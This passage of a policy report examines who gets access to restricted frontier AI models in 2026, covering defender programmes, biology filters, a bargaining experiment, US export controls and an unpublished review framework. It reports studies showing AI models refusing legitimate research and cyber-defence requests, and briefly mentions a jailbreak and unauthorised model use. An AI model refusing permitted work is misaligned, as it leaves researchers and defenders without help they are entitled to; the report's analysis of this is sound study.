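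The most promising part may be a pilot with MS-ISAC that gives a first group of public bodies and water systems training and hands-on help along with the model. This is close to what Ee and Kraprayoon asked for, but OpenAI hasn't said how large the group is, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. For governments with some staff of their own, OpenAI promised a week later to approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue at half price.

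Anthropic's programmes are smaller and in some ways more practical. Its state and local programme could give the full $100,000 to at most 150 governments, and it covers only models on public sale. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program brings in companies that already know the equipment, such as the industrial security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks and the industrial controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation. Rockwell's involvement could help utilities more than credits would, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw for all its customers. Anthropic admits that AI can't fix much of what makes infrastructure hard to defend, and wants to learn from the first group before expanding.

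The companies have reported how much help they are offering and how many people took part, but few results so far. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September, and its second meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states. Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half the states. None of these figures measures how many flaws a small utility or school has fixed. Until someone publishes that, the programmes are evidence that the developers recognise the gap, but weaker evidence that they have closed it.

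### People in other countries

All eleven of Anthropic's launch partners were American, and the only bank among them was JPMorganChase. The US Treasury also urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos's public release. A large bank in Frankfurt or Milan has many programmers, a security department and a lot of its own code. It received the fixes for Windows and Linux like everyone else, but it couldn't search its own systems with Mythos while JPMorganChase could. Lack of access clearly limited such a bank more than lack of staff did, and its customers bore the extra risk.

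Anthropic's June expansion partly corrected this. It covered more than 15 countries. According to IDM, an Australian trade publication, the Financial Times named 14 of them: eight in Europe, plus Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

The new members included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and Samsung, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic refused to publish the full list, so customers of a European bank can't tell whether their bank was on it.

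Ten days after the expansion, Anthropic switched off its newest models for everyone because of a US government order barring foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described the shutdown as a source of frustration across the security industry. Woodward and Rogoyski take it as proof that a country can lose access within days, however good its relations with the US government. They compare such a country to an organisation with too little money and outdated systems. Its attackers get stronger tools from open-weight models or by abusing ordinary accounts, while its defenders wait for someone else to grant them access.

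Almost no country can train its own frontier model, which is projected to cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027. Running an open-weight model on computers that the country controls costs tens to low hundreds of millions, and no foreign government can switch it off. Such a model can handle much of a defender's routine work, such as reading logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches are urgent. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "a floor, not parity". In July the British and American AI institutes tested whether Kimi K3, then a new Chinese open-weight model, could exploit 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

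The AI capability available to everyone has risen since that test, because GLM-5.3 came out weeks later and can build complete exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins. Their case is therefore stronger as a warning about dependence than as evidence that anyone has already been attacked because they lacked access to Mythos.

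Poorer countries, like rural utilities, are usually limited more by capacity than by access. Even a free model requires computers to run it and people who can judge its output. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals held government systems to ransom, years before Mythos existed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that restrictions will push poorer countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI also worries that the argument over frontier models distracts governments from dull but effective measures such as better login security.

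China and Russia are a separate case, because keeping the capability from them is part of the purpose of the restrictions. Disclosures by Chinese and Russian firms grew much more slowly than those by the Glasswing partners, as Mosk found for the Chinese firms. But the exclusion applies to manufacturers, whose customers may live anywhere. An iPhone owner in Shanghai gets Apple's fixes, while someone in Manchester with a cheap Chinese router depends on a manufacturer that Anthropic has barred from all its models and that had no comparable tool until Z.ai published one in August.

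## Does the argument hold outside computer security?

Much of the case for wide access depends on two facts about software patches. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, so one can protect millions of people, and a small firm with a programmer and a good model can write one. Neither is true of defences against disease, where an unrestricted model would give most people almost no protection. Simple checks can work against fraud however capable the scammer's model is. In bargaining, people do need a model as good as the other side's, but the restrictions in force since June 2026 hardly affect their access to one.

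### Defence against disease

When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities that no other source offered. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

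Suppose Anthropic had not blocked the model's use for biology, and someone at home had used it to design a promising vaccine. That person would still need a laboratory to make it, trials to show that it was safe and effective, a regulator's approval, a factory to produce a dose for each person protected, and clinics to give the injections. A malicious user would also need a laboratory, which limits what a model alone can do, but would not need trials, approval or clinics. Open access would therefore do very little to help most people protect themselves, and might greatly increase the harm a few dangerous people can do.

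A head start also helps defenders less against engineered diseases than against software attacks. Software defenders can use one to remove old flaws permanently, after which the restriction is no longer needed, but nobody can protect people in advance against every disease that someone might create. Governments could use the time to improve disease surveillance, build stockpiles and speed up vaccine production, but these take years, and open-weight models are only months behind the most capable models in general ability. By Commey's formula, a head start rarely works when defenders are so much slower than attackers.

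Supporters of restriction therefore need it to last much longer in biology than in software, so they face Toner's objection to permanent denial. The reasons for restricting are stronger in biology, but it's doubtful that the restriction will last any longer there. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Such controls might also limit open-weight models, whose users developers can't vet.

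### The cost to researchers

The same work can lead to a treatment or a weapon. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. A filter that blocks dangerous biology will therefore also block some medical research.

To measure how often AI agents refuse legitimate research, Wintermute and 15 co-authors (July 2026) gave them 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many agents refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task.

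Whether a request is refused depends largely on whose model a researcher uses. In May, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, 2026) found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other providers'. (At that ratio, if another provider refused one request in 22, Anthropic would refuse about half.) The margin of error is wide, from about 6 to 78 times on the more cautious calculation.

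More refusals do not necessarily mean better protection. Weidener also scored how well each model distinguished requests by risk, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better than they were at detecting requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

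Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The same month, in *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models.

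Biology researchers have found AI safeguards annoying. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described the daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May as "one of frustration". The Effective Altruism Forum post *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* gives a first-hand account of safeguards interfering with a legitimate question. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

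It's harder to show that any patient has received a treatment later as a result. By April 2026 no drug designed entirely by AI had got through phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* accepts that much of what slows drug development is policy and operations, not limited scientific ability. If a drug takes nine years to reach patients, including one year of design, and an unrestricted model would halve the design time, blocking the model delays the drug by six months. That delay could be fatal for someone who is already ill, but the drug would take eight and a half years even without the block.

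A researcher may also lose little by using a slightly weaker model, as long as its safeguards are off. Anthropic reports that on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. Opus also beat the previous Mythos, which scored 79.1%.

### Vetting life scientists

Both companies now give that permission to approved applicants. By August Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was developing with the US government. By November vetted life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter drug companies with unpublished compounds. Some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing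 exemption from this retention for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no equivalent for life scientists.

OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised model for biology and drug discovery, to selected business customers in April and to eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity and their affiliation with an organisation, and to show that the research fits that organisation's mission. A university laboratory can easily meet these conditions, but a scientist between jobs can't. Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme, by contrast, has a tier for individuals.

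You can't tell what someone intends to do from their affiliation, either. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. A state weapons programme can give its staff real laboratories and job titles, so identity checks will work better against lone amateurs than against the states that Anthropic cites.

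Even so, vetting suits biology better than it suits software. Many of the defenders who need advanced cyber capabilities are small and hard to check. Far fewer organisations can make and distribute a vaccine, and regulators already know them. AI developers can also help them directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme pays for government partners and vetted developers to use its model for early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. If that work succeeds, people will benefit without using the model themselves.

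### Fraud and persuasion

Attackers already use AI to create deceptive emails and clone websites, and AI has also become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Scammers also have to persuade strangers to give them money.

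People can protect themselves from a scam without out-arguing the scammer. Someone who gets a call from "the bank" can hang up and ring the number printed on their card, which works equally well however persuasive the caller is. A password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in, won't normally offer the bank's password on a copied website, because the address is different. A modest free AI model can suggest checks like these. Banks and email providers can also screen messages and payments for all their customers. That protection reaches people almost as easily as a software patch, although scammers can change their approach to get round it.

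A stronger model might help the target of persuasion more when there is no simple fact to check, as with a one-sided appeal for a political cause. The target could ask it for the best case on the other side. Two-tier access like Fable 5's doesn't prevent this, because persuasion isn't among the subjects Anthropic announced for the model's classifiers. It therefore leaves the balance between persuader and target much as it was. That balance would change if a developer sold its most persuasive model only to political campaigns or advertisers.

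Restriction can still contribute to fraud indirectly. If attackers steal records from the clinic's booking system because nobody found the flaw in time, a scammer who knows the date of a patient's last appointment will sound much more convincing.

### Bargaining through a weaker model

Haggling offers no such simple check, and when one side has a better negotiator, the other usually gets a worse result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people leave the haggling to models of unequal strength. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised the items, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

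Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People actually exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Measure | Result with Opus instead of Haiku |
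|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received as a seller, for the same item | $2.68 higher on average |
| Price paid as a buyer, for the same item | $2.45 lower on average |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness rating of the deals (4 is balanced) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% to 13% of the price, whether it was buying or selling. Some differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

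The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Tossing a coin for each person would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. These people could also compare all four outcomes, whereas a real customer sees only the deal their agent made. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

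This was a small experiment among colleagues selling cheap belongings, so the percentages may not carry over to a salary or an insurance settlement. Companies would also have more reason than colleagues to exploit a weak agent. But the result fits two of the critics' premises well. Anyone with ten minutes for an interview can use such a tool, and a stronger model on one side does not protect the other. If a developer withheld general ability from the public, people would lose money in dealings with those who had it, and no head start would make up for those losses.

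The current tiers don't withhold general ability. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. There is no obvious reason why Fable should negotiate worse than Mythos. The public was at a disadvantage in general ability for the nine weeks from April to June, when Anthropic withheld the whole model. Since then, the gap between Haiku and Opus has better reflected the inequality people face, which depends on what they can pay rather than on whether a company has vetted them.

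Legal disputes and dealings with public agencies probably fall in between. Someone appealing a refused benefit has to find the right rule and show that they meet it. A free model may be good enough for that, and a better one on the agency's side doesn't change the rule. Negotiating a settlement is more like selling the bicycle, because the outcome depends on which side judges its position better. The biology filters could matter in a few cases. A family suing a factory over polluted water might have its toxicology questions sent to a weaker model, while the factory's chemists could have approval to use Mythos.

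The fields compare as follows:

| Field | Who can defend | How fast defence spreads | What restriction costs the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Whoever controls the code, including small firms | Within weeks where updates are automatic; never on unsupported devices | Flaws stay open in software that no chosen defender checks |
| Biology | Laboratories, drug makers and health services | Over years, one dose at a time | Little direct protection; possibly later treatments |
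| Fraud and persuasion | Individuals, banks and email providers | Quickly through shared filters, slowly through habits | Little, while capable general models stay public |
| Bargaining and settlements | Each person, through their own agent | Not at all; one side's better model doesn't help the other | Worse deals that people may not notice, if it covers general ability |

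## Who decides who gets access?

Decisions about who can use restricted AI models help determine whose software gets repaired first. Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions themselves. Then the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and later it asked OpenAI to hold back a release. By August the government had a framework for reviewing new models, which it still hadn't published in mid-October.

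### How the companies chose

Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself, mainly because their software is widely used. But it didn't publish its method for ranking candidates, a full list of members or an appeal process for those it passed over.

Choosing by reach favours large companies, which tend to be good customers. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that both developers had often given major business customers early access. Amazon, whose cloud division was a launch partner, is also Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Any list of important software makers would include Amazon, so this doesn't show that Anthropic chose anyone for commercial reasons. But without published criteria, an outsider can't tell why JPMorganChase had Mythos Preview on the first day while the US cybersecurity agency CISA had to wait.

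OpenAI approved far more organisations and relied more on applications, so a small security firm could apply without waiting for an invitation. But OpenAI also hand-picked who got access to its most capable tools, such as the full security capabilities of GPT‑6 Astra.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that gave the government a role in these choices. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

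The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer then works with the government to choose those partners, the organisations allowed to use the model before its wider release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

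Those limits followed a fight within Trump's camp. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House invited technology executives to an earlier signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object. Trump signed the order twelve days later, after officials cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

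Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order gives the model to the government first and trusted partners next, but sets no date by which anyone else must get it. The partners' privileged access could therefore, in principle, last indefinitely. Many news reports described the 30 days differently, as a review before public release.

The government's 30 days may also shorten defenders' head start, because developers of open-weight models keep working while American officials test a new model. If they catch up four to seven months after it is ready, a full 30 days of government-only access takes up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. The loss is smaller if the review overlaps with the company's own tests. But in August, according to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves less room for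 overlap.

Other parts of the order could help the defenders the companies left out. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". He also ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and decide which patches are most urgent. The order included no new money for either task.

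### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop companies from shipping sensitive technology abroad without permission. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs a licence. The legal basis was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

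Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The letter therefore covered a French customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

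Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Officials may have had evidence that neither he nor Anthropic had seen.

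The government reversed itself in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense if what matters is who the users are, but it left everyone else without the safer version, Fable 5, for several more days.

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common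 scale for jailbreak severity.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American policy volatile and warned that it undercut safety and governance worldwide. Such volatility makes it hard for defenders to plan, because a security team that builds its work around a model needs to know that the model will still be available next week.

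### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT‑5.6 Sol to everyone. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead gave the model to roughly 20 customers, whom it didn't name. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It said it was cooperating because this was the quickest route to a general release.

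AsiaOne reported that the Trump administration had approved the customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether it had asked for permission or whether officials had rejected anyone.

OpenAI had judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber risk, so its safety rules didn't require the delay the government asked for. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Defenders outside the group had waited 13 days, far less than the nine weeks the public waited for a Mythos-class model in the spring.

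Politicians from different camps disliked the arrangement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said the administration was choosing "company by company" with no law or oversight. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warned that restricting access would betray the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier for winning the AI race with China.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. One of its sources said future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said the new clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving access. That role goes well beyond the order, which assigns the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs.

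A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that all testing was voluntary. Both accounts come from people CNBC didn't name. By then, though, the government had switched off one company's models and persuaded another to delay a release. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also reported that the administration was continuing Glasswing with Anthropic while keeping allies from the most powerful models.

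### A framework few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had shown it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

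The government has good reasons to keep the hacking test secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might also teach attackers something. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump's order classified only the test and the threshold. The government could publish how it chooses trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

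Axios learned some of the framework's contents from people who had attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, a developer has to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration are involved, and no single office is in charge.

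The framework exempts open models. The exemption makes little difference once people have downloaded a model, but it seems to apply before release too, when a review could still help. If so, a developer could avoid the process by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo. Few American companies may do this, because they have commercial reasons not to give away their best models. Because of the exemption, the framework also does nothing about the Chinese open-weight models that attackers can already use.

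Axios couldn't establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America. The law firm A&O Shearman had already urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves for selection, according to Just Security. A bank can pay lawyers to do that, but the firm that wrote a clinic's booking system probably wouldn't know which agency to call.

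Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked in September for the framework's text to be published. Stan also noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On 13 October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret, and that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share a model with other governments during the review.

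*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute could test them. The institute did test GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra, and published its results in December. But if it has to wait for a US review, it has less time to warn anyone before a model goes on sale.

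### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the government is licensing AI models without admitting it. Its author, Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article, says the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although Congress never explicitly gave him that power.

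Conner's best evidence is the order of events. Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its own. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", which made an officially voluntary process look much like getting a permit.

The June ban is legally compatible with Trump's promise not to require licences, though Conner sees a stark contradiction. The promise covers only the order's section on testing and early access, and another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, and from 12 to 30 June Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate cares less about which law the government uses than about whether it can still sell its model.

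Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that refuses a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted the administration's requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was banned, so the ban probably followed that refusal. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and officials may have acted on a real fear about the jailbreak. Still, other developers could see that refusing a request might lead to a ban.

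The order also had defenders, including the companies it affects. Before the June ban, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Tillipman suggests that the companies had practical reasons to welcome it, since they expected to help write the terms and could use their acceptance of a voluntary system to argue against a compulsory one. Even Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of any check on the president.

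Conner describes companies that gave in to pressure, but Just Security worries that the largest ones will benefit, because a private arrangement with the White House helps them keep smaller rivals out. The order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI plainly disliked having to delay Sol but had seen the new rules in August, while companies without an invitation had not.

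### Three sources of pressure

The government has three main ways to influence access without a licensing law.

| Tool | What the government can do | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before any foreign national uses a model, with immediate effect | Apply for a licence, or negotiate as Anthropic did |
| Conditions on government contracts | Favour or insist on suppliers whose models have gone through review | Challenge the published terms, or give up the business |
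| Voluntary agreements | Test a model before release and ask for changes or a delay | Refuse, and risk the other two |

Export controls are fast and severe, but they are poorly suited to this purpose because they sort people by nationality, which is a weak indicator of whether someone is an attacker. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 under the June letter, while a German hospital's security team would have lost it.

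Contracts work more slowly. Tillipman, who studies government purchasing, explains that an agency can require bidders to go through the review, or can count it in their favour. Suppose two companies offer an agency the same kind of AI tool. One scores 80 points out of 100. The other scores 76 but gets 8 more for having gone through the review, so it wins by 84 to 80. The losing company didn't have to go through the review, but it probably will next time.

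The pressure can reach developers that never sell to the government directly. A contractor that builds a product on someone else's model may have to promise the government that the model meets certain conditions, and will demand the same promise from the developer. Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, a security check for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was eventually written into law. The review of AI models could develop the same way, although its standards, unlike FedRAMP's, are not public.

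Voluntary agreements are the oldest of these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, examine their models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. After Trump signed his order, officials told CAISI to stop reporting its results publicly while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. The public thus lost a source of independent information about new models as the government's role was growing.

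### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

A developer usually knows best what its model can do. It knows much less about which water plants or payment systems a country most depends on, and it has no access to secret intelligence about who plans to attack them. The government has that information, but it hasn't always put its experts in charge. Trump gave the NSA the decision on which models to cover, although CAISI had the most experience of testing them. Tillipman accepts that the NSA is well placed to judge the threat, but thinks it's the wrong body to run a standard that could determine which companies can sell to the government. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Lutnick as central to the talks during the June dispute, while CAISI's director held the technical meetings.

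Developers and the government both have conflicts of interest when deciding who gets access. A developer wants to please its biggest customers, and limiting a model to important organisations is good advertising. The government buys AI from the companies whose releases it reviews. When it banned Fable 5, it was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a "supply-chain risk". The department had done so after Anthropic refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a month of exclusive access to a new model to prepare attacks. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but agencies have not made those limits public.

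In principle, a government is easier to hold to account. Voters can replace it, Congress can question it and courts can overrule it. A court temporarily blocked the supply-chain label and an accompanying ban on government use of Anthropic's technology, but that was a formal decision that Anthropic could challenge. If an official asks a company to delay a release or leave someone off a list, there may be nothing for a judge to review. The June order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so an organisation that fails to become a trusted partner can't use the order to sue.

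Congress could change this by passing a law. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models if the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no developer should decide such things alone. Conner names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems, and wants any law to let companies challenge a restriction in court. Several senators have also written to the administration asking about the framework.

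Private companies owe a rejected organisation even less of an explanation. But as long as the companies choose partners separately, a security firm that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI. If the government has to approve every partner, as CNBC's source described, a single refusal could keep that firm from both companies' newest models.

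## How are the tiers enforced, and whom do they shut out by mistake?

Developers enforce two-tier access with software that screens what people ask a public model, and with an application process for people who need more access. The software mistakenly stops honest defenders along with attackers, and the application process works less well for people without an employer to vouch for them. Meanwhile, at least one group used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without permission.

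### A request to check some code

Suppose that in October 2026 a technician at the firm that wrote the clinic's booking system asked Claude Fable 5.1, a public model, to look for flaws in the code. A safeguard classifier would have checked the request first. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it would also have checked everything else the model read, including files and search results. So a sample of attack code in the firm's test folder could have caused a block, even if the technician had forgotten it was there.

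When Fable 5 returned to public sale in July, Anthropic explained that its classifiers sort security requests into four groups. ("Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.)

| Group | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits; break-in tests; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
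| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws; reading logs; responding to an attack | Allow |

The technician's request could belong to either of the middle groups, depending on how hard the flaws are to find, which nobody knows yet. The policy also limits what the firm can gain from Fable. The model may help with flaws that a weaker model would also find, but the classifiers should stop it from finding those that only a model of its class can, which are the flaws the firm most needs it for.

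Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. During the June dispute with the US government, the company added a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

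If the classifier blocks the request, the conversation normally switches to Claude Opus 4.8 and stays there unless the technician switches back. Companies that connect their own software to Fable have to set up this switch themselves. Otherwise the answer stops, with a code giving the reason. A scanning program that ignores the code could report no flaws in a file the model never finished checking.

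Opus may well find a flaw in the booking system. But if the technician then asks for an exploit to prove the flaw is real, Opus's own safeguards will probably block that too. The technician can reword the request, give up, or apply for verified access.

A firm approved to use Opus 5.5 without safeguards already has most of the benefit of the more expensive Mythos 5.2, at least on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Opus scored 81.3% without safeguards and Mythos scored 89.6%.

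### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that American college students made during a cyber defence competition, in which they protected live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but AI models refused or answered too vaguely to help in 12.2% of cases.

The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without such words.

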